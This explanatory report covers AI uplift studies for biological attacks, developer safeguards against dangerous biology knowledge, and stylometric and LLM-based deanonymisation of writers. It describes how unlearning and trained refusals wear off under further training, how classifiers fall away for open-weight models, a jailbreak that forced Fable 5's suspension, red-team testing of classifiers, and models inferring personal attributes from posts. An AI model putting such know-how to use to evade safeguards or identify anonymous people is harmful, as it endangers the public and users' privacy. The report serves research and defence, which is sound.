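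The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a more worrying account than the Active Site trial. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, the institute found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone. It also reported that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that models were more helpful than experts with doctorates in troubleshooting experiments.

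The fivefold figure is for writing a plan, so it belongs with the written tests, where Zhang and colleagues also found a large effect. That novices can succeed with a model does not by itself show that the model helped, since five of Active Site's 76 novices succeeded without one. The claim about solving problems during experiments is harder to reconcile with the 2025 trial, although a model can give better help than an expert and most beginners can still fail to finish.

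Laboratory evidence has not kept up with new models. In September 2026 *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* still relied on the mid-2025 Active Site trial to assess novices' practical work. One of the trial's co-authors, writing for METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes that companies released four new frontier models while it was running. He proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests still give sensible results. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, a well-known set of written biology questions. He thinks finding people who can run a trial well is a bigger obstacle than money.

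The forecasters gave a median estimate of 7% success for the model group if the study were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11% by 2030. They had overestimated the first result, so these estimates may be an overcorrection. Parry and colleagues also point out that models have improved on written benchmarks faster than most forecasters expected.

Before seeing the trial's results, the forecasters estimated a 0.3% chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. After seeing them, the 65 who answered a second survey gave a median of 0.2%. They would raise their estimate to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of people with models succeeded, compared with 5% without. They therefore judged that a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double or triple the danger,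 because an attacker also needs materials, money and a wish to do harm.

### Whether experts matter more than novices

Some biosecurity researchers think that trials with novices test the wrong people. A trained biologist who lacks one piece of knowledge may need only one good answer, and will notice if the model gives a bad one. Experts would then gain from a new model before novices do, and governments that waited for a trial in which beginners succeeded would learn of the danger late.

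Past attacks partly support this argument. Aum Shinrikyo, the sect that released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had members with graduate training in chemistry and biology. American investigators concluded that a senior biodefence scientist had posted the anthrax letters of 2001. But the sect's attempts to make biological weapons failed, so expertise in a related field doesn't guarantee success.

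The strongest argument for worrying about novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would use a biological weapon if they could. A country of 300 million people would contain 300 such people, while its 200,000 biologists with doctorates would include 0.2 on average, a ratio of 1,500 to 1. If each expert had a 10% chance of success, novices would be the greater danger if each had more than about a 0.007% chance. A trial with 153 people is far too small to detect a chance that low.

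This calculation assumes that the wish to attack is equally common in both groups and that even the least able novices have some chance of success. Neither assumption is known to be true. If most novices have no chance, their numbers add nothing to the risk. The Active Site results suggest that ability is very uneven. Between 5% and 7% of people completed the whole core sequence, but only about 2% to 3% would have managed both DNA assembly and virus production if success at the two were unrelated. The same few people tended to succeed at everything, so an average effect could hide a larger one among the most able.

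Trials with experts have so far used written tasks. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists gained more than students, though neither gain was significant. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which describes the model's safety tests, reports a clearer gain. Biologists with doctorates earned 64% of the available marks for a written plan with a model's help, compared with 37% with the internet alone. None of the plans was fully workable. A laboratory trial might find a larger effect for experts than for novices, because experts already have the practical skill, or a smaller one if experts would have solved most of the problems without a model.

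Such a trial would be hard to run. According to the METR article, expert teams are harder to recruit, and new work has no established protocol to measure success against. Experts also differ from one another much more than beginners do. Researchers could partly account for this variation by having each expert do two similar tasks in random order, one with a model and one without, and comparing each person's two results.

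Company records also offer evidence about experts. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked the chats. The cases show that people with relevant training, whom the novice trials leave out, ask models for help with risky work. They don't show that Claude gave these scientists anything they couldn't have found elsewhere, or that any of them meant harm, since research on dangerous pathogens can also serve vaccines and public health.

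A person's starting skill may also affect the size of the gain in subjects other than biology. The UK AI Security Institute commissioned RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (2026), an uplift study of people below expert level. Results may not carry over between hacking and biology, because a hacker can test an answer in seconds while a biologist may wait days for cells to grow.

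### Attackers who used chatbots

Police have found chatbot conversations in the records of people who carried out attacks. On 1 January 2025 a serving American special forces soldier shot himself in a rented Tesla Cybertruck, which then exploded outside a hotel in Las Vegas and slightly injured seven people. Police said he had used ChatGPT to prepare and had asked it about explosives. The sheriff said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build an explosive device. OpenAI said the model's answers contained information that was already public and warnings against harmful or illegal activity.

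In May 2025 a bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killed the man who brought it and injured four other people. According to federal investigators, records from an AI chat application showed that he had asked about explosives. They also accused a second man of supplying large amounts of chemicals and of experimenting with him at his home some weeks earlier. The second man died in custody before the evidence could be tested at trial.

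According to these records, both attackers consulted a chatbot, but this can't show uplift because nobody knows what the men would have done without one. The soldier had years of military training. The Palm Springs bomber apparently had a human accomplice, who may have contributed more than any chatbot. People also built large bombs long before language models existed, so the baseline for explosives is very different from that for viruses, where most novices fail even in a well-stocked laboratory.

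Counting such cases won't show whether chatbots help novices either. As people use chatbots for more everyday questions, investigators will find chatbot use in more attackers' histories even if the chatbots add nothing, as happened with search engines. Police records also leave out anyone who gave up because a model refused or gave them wrong advice.

Full records could bring investigators closer to an answer. If the records showed that someone had searched the web for weeks without solving a problem, then got the solution from a chatbot and used it the next day, that would be fairly strong evidence of uplift in one case. The public accounts of Las Vegas and Palm Springs contain no such sequence.

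## How can dangerous know-how be kept out of a model's answers?

For Active Site's laboratory trial, the developers switched off the classifiers that screen ordinary users' requests to their models. Those classifiers supplement safeguards that act earlier. A developer can filter a model's training text, remove knowledge after training and train the model to refuse. The developer can also screen requests and answers, and relax the screening for people whose identity and work it has checked.

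### Filtering what the model reads

A model can't recall facts it never learned, so developers can filter pretraining data by using software to remove documents on dangerous subjects before training. But a training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, and checking each one carefully would be expensive.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered training documents in two steps. A quick keyword search cleared about 92% of them, then a small classifier separated text close to weapons work from ordinary biology in the rest. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

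The team trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed all the pretraining documents that the keywords had flagged, about 8% of the total. They then tested the models on harmless biology that is close to what a weapon-maker would need to know. The filtered models scored about as well as chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. Filtering did not lower their scores on subjects outside biology.

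The test questions came from WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for random guessing, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone.

Filtering the pretraining data protected best against tampering. Anyone who has a model's weights can train it further on the text that the developer left out. Safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training, while the filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens. This was a much tougher test than earlier ones, but it took around 17 hours on two high-end chips, so it doesn't show what a well-funded group could do.

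Filtering doesn't help when someone shows the model the missing facts. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when they could see the abstract. The researchers point out that a person who can find the right paper may not need the model much. That is reassuring for single facts, but less so for a long project, where the hard part may be combining twenty papers.

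Adding false biology to the models' training brought no convincing gain over filtering alone, and it often raised their scores on the dangerous questions.

The largest open-weight models have about 400 times as many weights as the ones in this experiment, and a larger model might work out some of the missing facts from the biology left in its training data. A strict filter also removes legitimate science, which would make the model less useful to someone developing a vaccine. By August 2025, several leading developers had said that they filtered pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

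### Removing knowledge after training

Developers have to filter training data before pretraining, so fixing a problem they find later would mean repeating the most expensive stage. Knowledge removal, which researchers usually call unlearning, changes a finished model instead.

Much of this work began with *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of 3,668 questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Earlier tests of dangerous knowledge were mostly private and narrow, as *Exploration Hacking* (2026) explains, so outside researchers had few ways to measure whether a remedy worked. Li and colleagues also proposed removing dangerous knowledge by training the model further, so that hazardous text disrupts its internal activity while ordinary text produces nearly the same activity as before. The method lowered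 scores on WMDP and largely preserved the model's general ability.

O'Brien and colleagues compared their filter with a later method of this kind, called circuit breaking. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse when models judged each answer separately. It also worked where filtering had failed, because the treated models had trouble answering even when given the abstract. The drawback is that a virologist who wants help with a paper would get a model that can't make use of it.

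However, the removed knowledge came back quickly when the team trained the models further on Wikipedia articles unrelated to weapons. A company that adapts such a model to its own documents could undo the safeguard without knowing it was there. Despite its name, unlearning seems to make knowledge hard to reach without erasing it. This may be good enough for a closed model, because only the developer can retrain it. Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best overall, but no combination withstood every attack.

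### Training the model to refuse

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the model. In an OpenAI experiment by Yuan and colleagues, rewarding safe, partial answers to dual-use requests worked better than plain refusal training.

How readily a model refuses can change from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions that Anthropic's app adds to each conversation improved the results, but a business that builds a product on the model may not include them.

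Even reliable refusals can't separate a student from a poisoner who asks the same question, so developers combine refusals with other safeguards for the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI describes three layers of protection against the misuse of its models for hacking: trained refusals, classifiers outside the model, and a later search for misuse that the first two missed.

### Screening requests and answers

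Anthropic trains its safeguard classifiers using a "constitution", a set of written rules about which content to allow and which to block. Another model writes thousands of example conversations that follow or break the rules, and the classifier learns from those. If a new danger appears, the developer can update the rules and retrain the classifier without changing the main model.

The first version, in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), used one classifier to check requests and another to check answers. On 5,000 conversations from Anthropic's Claude app, it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. It also increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%, which is a lot for a check that almost every conversation passes.

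In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the request classifier with one that reads the answer together with the request. They paid testers to try to get past each system, using eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 attempts against the older design and two in 226,000 against the new one, a rate less than half as high. These counts are small, however, and if the two designs were equally strong, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the new one about a quarter of the time.

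The new classifier used about 50% more compute than the old pair, so the team looked for ways to reduce it. In the final system, a first check that needs very little compute reads the internal activity that the main model already produces as it writes. Only suspicious conversations go on to a slower, more accurate check. The first check can be oversensitive because it passes conversations on instead of blocking them. The final system used one-fortieth as much compute as the new classifier alone and flagged 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

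### Why a tiny error rate still blocks many biologists

People planning a biological attack are so rare that a classifier that wrongly flags only 0.05% of harmless questions can still block far more harmless questions than harmful ones. Suppose that 100,000 biologists each ask a model 20 questions a week, and that 20 of those two million questions come from someone who means harm. If the classifier catches 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, it blocks about 1,000 harmless questions, which are more than 98% of all the questions it blocks.

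The false-positive rate for biologists would probably be much higher than 0.05%. That figure is an average over all of Claude's traffic, most of which doesn't resemble weapons research. If biology made up 1% of the traffic and every wrong flag fell on it, the false-positive rate for biology questions would be 5%.

| False-positive rate on biology questions | Harmful questions blocked | Harmless questions blocked | Precision | Biologists blocked at least once that week |
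|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 19 of 20 | 1,000 | 1.9% | About 1% |
| 5% | 19 of 20 | 100,000 | 0.02% | About 64% |

The last column rests on the assumption that errors fall on biologists at random. In practice, someone who studies influenza would run into them daily, while a botanist might never see one.

For half of its blocks to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless question in 100,000, so a developer should expect most of the people it blocks to be innocent. A university could not accuse students of cheating on such weak evidence, but a developer can reasonably block questions on it, because a wrongly blocked biologist usually loses some time, while a missed request could, in the worst case, contribute to an epidemic.

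### Claude Fable 5 and the weaker model behind it

Anthropic made that trade openly in June 2026. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the company had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. It no longer thought this was enough, because it feared well-resourced groups doing high-risk research and its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the outer shell of a virus that doctors use to deliver gene therapy. Anthropic's newest models beat specialised software without any training for the task, and the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

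The classifiers on Fable 5 therefore caught most requests about biology and chemistry. They also covered hacking and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's answers. Anthropic's apps passed a flagged request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and told the user. A student who asked about cell division would still get a good answer instead of a refusal. Anthropic reported that requests were passed on in fewer than 5% of sessions.

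That average hid large differences between subjects, as outside testers discovered. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter *The Batch*, collected their results:

| Tester or test | Share of tasks that Fable 5 refused or passed on |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis, a general index | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, long practical tasks | About 35% |
| Vals AI, biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

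Developers who connected to the model directly got a refusal unless they had switched on the fallback to Opus. Vals AI scored Fable 5 both ways on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The score was 93.18% when Opus, the weaker model, answered the questions Fable 5 refused, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures, which moved Fable 5 from second place to 94th. On Vals AI's overall index, which contains little science, the same change lowered the score by about a fifth of a point. Without the fallback, a chemist would have found the model close to useless, though an accountant would have noticed little difference.

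People have circumvented safeguards of this kind. One technique that worked on Fable 5 led the American government to impose export controls in June. Anthropic suspended the model on 12 June, three days after its launch. Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, that the model had returned with a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

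In August Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier by rewriting its rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining it. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says this cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Most of the benefit probably went to people asking about symptoms, test results and schoolwork, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

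The company's own examples show why that last part is hard. A rule that blocked work on dangerous substances would have blocked the development of both live vaccines and captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the pathogen it protects against. They developed captopril by isolating the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure collapse.

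Classifiers also reduce users' privacy. Anthropic now keeps all requests to its most capable models, and the answers, for 30 days so that it can detect attacks spread over many conversations and correct false positives. It logs each time an employee views them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to test Fable 5 because it would have had to hand over its secret questions. Someone who uses the model to edit an anonymous complaint about her employer faces a similar problem, because Anthropic keeps a copy of her draft for 30 days.

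### Wider access for people the developer has checked

Classifiers screen the request, while vetted access depends on who is making it. In its system card for the June models, Anthropic (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of one model. The public gets Fable, and selected organisations get Mythos, with some safeguards lifted.

Anthropic first released Mythos 5 to companies that defend important software. By November, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations doing beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity could apply for access through verification programmes. OpenAI has taken a similar approach to hacking. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that the company limited GPT-6 Astra to defensive work, such as checking code for flaws, and planned to allow more advanced uses for trusted members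 of a programme called Daybreak.

Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so comparing them shows how much ability Fable, the public version, loses to its safeguards. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the software blogger paddo (2026) points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for the 5.1 models. Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of practical computing tasks, because the hacking safeguards had interfered with tasks that involved no hacking. Vetted users get that lost performance back. Such a comparison measures the benefit of wider access but can't measure the risk.

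Vetting would also reduce false positives. If nine in ten of the 100,000 biologists passed a check and then used the model without the classifier, wrongly blocked questions would fall from 100,000 a week to 10,000. The biologists still subject to the classifier would probably be students, people between jobs and researchers at institutions the developer doesn't recognise.

The checks are less likely to stop insiders. The senior biodefence scientist whom American investigators blamed for the anthrax letters of 2001 would presumably have passed any check of his credentials. Such a programme therefore still needs some monitoring of what its members do, and Anthropic says that verified biologists remain subject to safeguards, though more permissive ones.

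O'Brien and colleagues suggest another arrangement, in which a developer could filter dangerous biology out of the pretraining data and keep it in a separate library that the model could consult only for trusted users. They had found that a filtered model can still use facts it is shown. This is a weakness of filtering, but here it would let the model answer trusted users' questions. A stolen copy of the model would also contain less of this information.

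### What survives when anyone can download the model

Few of these safeguards last once people can download a model's weights.

| Safeguard | What happens in an open-weight model |
|---|---|
| Filtered pretraining data | Resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile training, but the model can use facts it is shown |
| Knowledge removal | Wears off with further training, even on harmless text |
| Trained refusals | Users can remove them with some further training |
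| Classifiers | Users can run the model without them |
| Vetted access | Doesn't apply, because anyone can download the model |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers can still add classifiers. Many people will use a hosted copy because the largest models need far more computing power than a home computer has. The classifiers protect against casual misuse but do little against a group that can rent the hardware and run its own copy.

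Of the five methods, only filtering has held up well under extensive retraining, and a developer has to decide on it before pretraining starts. It also withholds the most from legitimate users, since nobody can restore the missing biology for a trusted laboratory without supplying it again.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Safeguards on a closed model matter less once an open model can do the same things. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far open models lag by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score on a broad index of abilities. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better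 open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, because developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. The true gap is longer still, because laboratories also have closed models that they haven't released.

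None of these figures is specific to biology, so they don't show that Ergo is as good at virology as Fable 5, even though the two models' overall scores match. Anthropic thought Fable 5's knowledge of biology too dangerous to offer to the public without strict screening. If Ergo were equally good at virology, Fable 5's classifiers would no longer stop anyone able to run Ergo without safeguards, but they would still hinder biologists who use Claude. Anthropic's restrictions may therefore give governments and laboratories some months to prepare, depending on what the developers of open models choose to leave out of them.

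*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws, and reduced it before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro differs from its predecessor, Kimi K3, mainly in its post-training. If Moonshot made the reduction at that stage, the experiments on knowledge removal suggest that further training might reverse it. Moonshot also can't apply the reduction to copies of Kimi K3 that people had already downloaded.

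## How can a text reveal who wrote it?

People were identifying anonymous writers long before language models existed. Stylometry is the measurement of writing style, often to identify an author. It works because people differ consistently in small habits they rarely notice. *Is Writing Style Sufficient to Deanonymize Material Posted Online?* (2012), by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, gives the example of "since" and "because", which are nearly interchangeable but which different people use in different proportions. One such preference is weak evidence of identity, but hundreds together form a profile.

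Function words such as "of", "to" and "but" are especially useful for identifying an author, because nobody can write without them and few people choose them deliberately. Punctuation and short sequences of characters also help. For instance, the frequency of "n't" reflects how often someone uses contractions, and the frequencies of "ise" and "ize" reflect a spelling preference.

### The Federalist Papers

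In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the American Constitution. Lists attributed to Hamilton and to Madison later disagreed about who had written 12 of them. Mosteller and Wallace (1963), in *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, tried to resolve the dispute by counting words. Sentence length did not distinguish the two men, since their undisputed papers averaged 34.55 words a sentence for Hamilton and 34.59 for Madison. The best single clue was "upon", which Hamilton used about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000.

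Suppose that a disputed paper has 2,000 words and "upon" is not among them. At his usual rate Hamilton would have used it six times, and Madison a third of a time. If each man scattered the word at random at a steady rate, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, and the chance of finding none would be *e* to the power of minus the expected number:

Hamilton: *e*^(−6) ≈ 0.0025

Madison: *e*^(−1/3) ≈ 0.72

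Madison was therefore about 290 times as likely as Hamilton to produce a paper without the word "upon". Multiplying this likelihood ratio by the odds held before counting gives the odds that Madison wrote the paper. A historian who started at 1,000 to 1 for Hamilton would still favour him by about 3.5 to 1. The evidence is also fragile, since a single "upon" would reduce the ratio to 16 and a second would reduce it to about 1.

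Hamilton's rate wasn't steady, either. Mosteller and Wallace found that many words vary more from passage to passage than a Poisson distribution allows, so they also used the negative binomial distribution, in which an author's rate can change. If Hamilton's use of "upon" varied between papers as much as they found between 200-word passages, he would leave it out of about 2.4% of papers this long, and the ratio would drop from 290 to about 30.

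### Adding up many words

With logarithms, the evidence from different words can be added. Under the Poisson assumption, each word contributes

*x* log(*μ*H / *μ*M) − *w*(*μ*H − *μ*M)

where *x* is the number of times it occurs, *w* is the paper's length in thousands of words, and *μ*H and *μ*M are the two men's rates per thousand. A positive result favours Hamilton and a negative one Madison. The missing "upon" contributes −5.67. In a simplified example from Mosteller and Wallace, Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times. Four uses in the same paper would then contribute −2.27, or about 10 to 1 for Madison. The sum is −7.94, which is about 2,800 to 1.

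Adding log odds is only correct if the words vary independently. For a writer who often uses "on the other hand", the words "other" and "hand" might each give odds of 10 to 1. Adding their log odds would give combined odds of 100 to 1, even though the second word almost always comes with the first and so adds almost no new evidence. Mosteller and Wallace estimated that such connections called for cutting their log odds by about 9%, which would reduce odds of 8.9 million to 1 to about 2.1 million to 1.

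In their final analysis, Mosteller and Wallace used 30 words and assigned all 12 disputed Federalist papers to Madison rather than Hamilton. The evidence was weakest for No. 55, at 80 to 1 after adjustments. To their surprise, common words such as "by", "to" and "this" together provided more evidence than "upon". They also warned readers not to take odds in the millions literally, because the chance that they had blundered in the calculations, or that one man had heavily edited the other's draft, is much higher than one in a million.

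Editing is a problem for this method. The newspaper version of No. 58 contained an "upon" missing from the book edition that Mosteller and Wallace mostly used, and restoring it weakens the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16. Joseph Rudman, of Carnegie Mellon University's English department, argues that many of the disputed papers, perhaps all, were collaborations. A test that only chooses between two men can't easily detect collaboration. Mosteller and Wallace thought it unlikely that Madison had rewritten Hamilton's drafts, because he would have had to change an enormous number of small words to match his own habits so well.

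### Burrows's Delta

In 2002 John Burrows proposed a simpler measure that handles any number of candidates. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, give it as

Δ = (1/*n*) Σ |*z*ᵢ(1) − *z*ᵢ(2)|, where *z* = (*p* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *n* is the number of words compared, and *p* is how often a word occurs in a text. *μ* is the word's average rate across the collection, and *σ* is the standard deviation, which measures how much the rate varies between texts. Subtracting one *z* from the other cancels the average, so Delta is the mean difference in rates, measured in standard deviations. The candidate with the smallest Delta is the best match.

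An invented example with three words, in uses per 1,000 words, shows why the scaling matters:

| Word | Standard deviation | Anonymous text | Author A | Author B | Distance to A | Distance to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 8 | 64 | 56 | 68 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| and | 5 | 26 | 28 | 29 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| but | 1 | 6.5 | 6 | 4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Delta | | | | | 0.63 | 1.20 |

Without scaling, B would be the closer match, because B's rates differ from those in the anonymous text by 9.5 uses in total and A's by 10.5. But rates of "the" vary far more between texts than rates of "but", so a gap of 2.5 uses of "but" is much stronger evidence of a different author than a gap of eight uses of "the". Real studies compare the rates of a hundred words or more.

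Delta, like the Federalist sums, treats words as independent. In *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta*, Stein and Argamon call this assumption false but perhaps a reasonable approximation, and conclude that the method suits only texts of a single type. Machine-learning systems have mostly replaced Delta where accuracy is the only goal, but scholars still use it because they can see which words produced the result.

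### When the author may not be on the list

Some candidate always has the smallest Delta, even if none of them wrote the text. This isn't a problem in closed attribution, where the author is known to be one of the candidates, as most historians assume for the Federalist Papers. An employer who compares an unsigned complaint with the emails of 30 staff may be facing an open case, because a former employee or a customer could have written it. The software then needs a threshold for Delta above which it names nobody, and the employer has to decide how much risk of accusing an innocent person to accept when setting it.

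Verification means deciding only whether two texts have the same author. A school might use it to check whether a pupil wrote the essay she handed in. *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (2019) adapted Delta to this task as a baseline for its own method. It added other authors as decoys and accepted the essay if the pupil was still the closest match. The result depends on the choice of decoys. If they all write very differently from the pupil, an essay by her older sister could easily pass.

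### When topic passes for style

A program that compares all the words in two texts may detect only that they share a topic, such as sailing. If one person wrote every sailing post in the collection, the program will seem to recognise her style until she writes about another subject or someone else writes about sailing. Mosteller and Wallace excluded words such as "war" for this reason. They also distrusted pronouns, whose frequency depends on whether a writer is telling a story or arguing a case. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) also removed pronouns, and words that appeared in too few of the texts, before calculating Delta.

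The same problem affects embeddings, the lists of numbers a neural network produces to represent texts. General-purpose embeddings place texts with similar meanings close together. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, used them to pick out one journalist's articles from a set in which half were by that journalist. The embeddings worked about as well as guessing at random. Journalists on the same beat cover the same events, so similar content was a poor guide to authorship.

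### From two authors to 100,000

Until about 2012, studies that relied on style alone distinguished at most around 300 authors. Narayanan, Paskov and colleagues (2012), in *On the feasibility of internet-scale author identification*, raised this to 100,000. They removed three posts from a blog and had software rank all the blogs as possible sources of those posts. The software used about 1,200 features, including function words, the share of capitalised words and the grammatical structure of sentences, but no words that would reveal the subject.

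The top guess was right 20% of the time, compared with one in 100,000 for a random guess. In 35% of cases the right blog was among the top 20, a list short enough for a person to check by hand. When the software answered only if it was confident, 80% of its answers were right, but it correctly identified half as many authors. Out of 100,000 anonymous authors, it would name about 12,500 and be right about 10,000 of them.

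Those posts came from the same blog as the comparison text, but an anonymous critic is unlikely to post on a blog already known to be theirs. The team therefore used Google profiles that listed two blogs to find about 2,000 pairs by the same person, and tried to match one blog in each pair to the other. Accuracy fell to about 12%. Overdorf and Greenstadt (2016), in *Blogs, Twitter Feeds, and Reddit Comments*, also found that leading methods did worse when the known and anonymous texts came from different kinds of site. The true author was among the candidates in all of Narayanan's tests, so the 80% figure is too optimistic for cases where the author may not be.

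Later researchers let the software learn which features matter. They build a style embedding by training a neural network on pairs of texts, so that it places two texts by the same author close together and texts by different authors far apart. If the two texts by one author are about different subjects, the network can't match them by topic. Once trained, it can compare texts by people who were not in its training data. Forums supply plenty of training text, and one research collection of Reddit posts covers a million users.

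General-purpose embeddings can also identify people who write about distinctive subjects. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) imagined an AI company trying to recognise former customers who now reach its chatbot through an anonymising service. They used a Google embedding model to match anonymous conversations to earlier ones, and set the threshold to wrongly match at most 10% of people who weren't former customers. At that threshold, they correctly identified at least one conversation for 50% to 75% of software developers using coding agents, and for up to about 10% of ordinary chatbot users.

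The developers' result comes from only about 30 people. Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses and project names, but someone who works on one program for months keeps describing the same problems, which probably made the developers easier to match. The risk for ordinary users is more modest than it sounds. If half of the people using the service were former customers, the company would wrongly match about as many strangers as it correctly identified customers, so at most half of its matches would be right. Still, the typical conversation in that group had only 45 words from the user, far fewer than the posts in the blog study.

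### Guessing facts about the writer

A text can help narrow down who wrote it even when there is no other writing by the author to compare it with. In attribute inference, a model predicts facts such as age, home town or occupation from casual remarks. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a post that mentions traffic at the "Industrial Area roundabout", a crowded mall before the Muslim sunset prayer, the price of karak (a spiced tea), and coming home from school in 2010 to watch the Asian Games. The Industrial Area is a district of Doha, in Qatar, and someone who was at secondary school in 2010 is now about 28 to 33.

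In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) were the first to measure this ability in language models across many attributes. They collected 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled up to eight attributes for each person by hand. They then asked nine models for their three best guesses at each attribute. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was correct for 85.5% of the labels, and one of its three guesses was correct for 95.2%.

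| Attribute | GPT-4's first guess correct |
|---|---|
| Sex | 97.8% |
| Place of birth | 92.7% |
| Relationship status | 91.5% |
| Location | 86.2% |
| Age | 78.3% |
| Occupation | 71.6% |
| Education | 67.8% |
| Income | 62.5% |

In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 inferred that a commuter was in Melbourne from their complaint about waiting for a "hook turn", a manoeuvre the city is known for. Even after commercial software had removed every place name it could find, GPT-4 still got 55% of locations right. The researchers estimate that the model did the work for a hundredth of the cost of human labellers. This matters more for privacy than the model's accuracy, because a patient human could already make such inferences about one person, but not about a million people.

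GPT-4's 85.5% is a share of the labels scored, not of Reddit users. The researchers chose forums where people were likely to mention personal details, and scored only the labels they were fairly certain of. That left 1,066 labels, or about two of the eight attributes per person. The researchers had also inferred the labels themselves without checking them with the users, so a model could score well by making the same mistakes as a human reader.

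A later test in *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) avoided that last problem. It used 93,591 comments from 208 Reddit users who had stated their age and sex on the site, and excluded comments that revealed either directly. GPT-4o read each user's history in a single pass and scored 92.1% overall, although seven histories were too long for it. The scoring for age was generous, since any range that included the true age counted as correct, and random guessing would identify sex correctly about half the time. Newer models may do better.

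Khan and colleagues also built a system that records which comments support each guess. It was less accurate, at 84.6%, but typically cited only about 3% of a person's comments. From those comments alone, a model could still infer the attribute 52% of the time, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random comments. So a few comments may reveal much more about a person than the rest of what they write.

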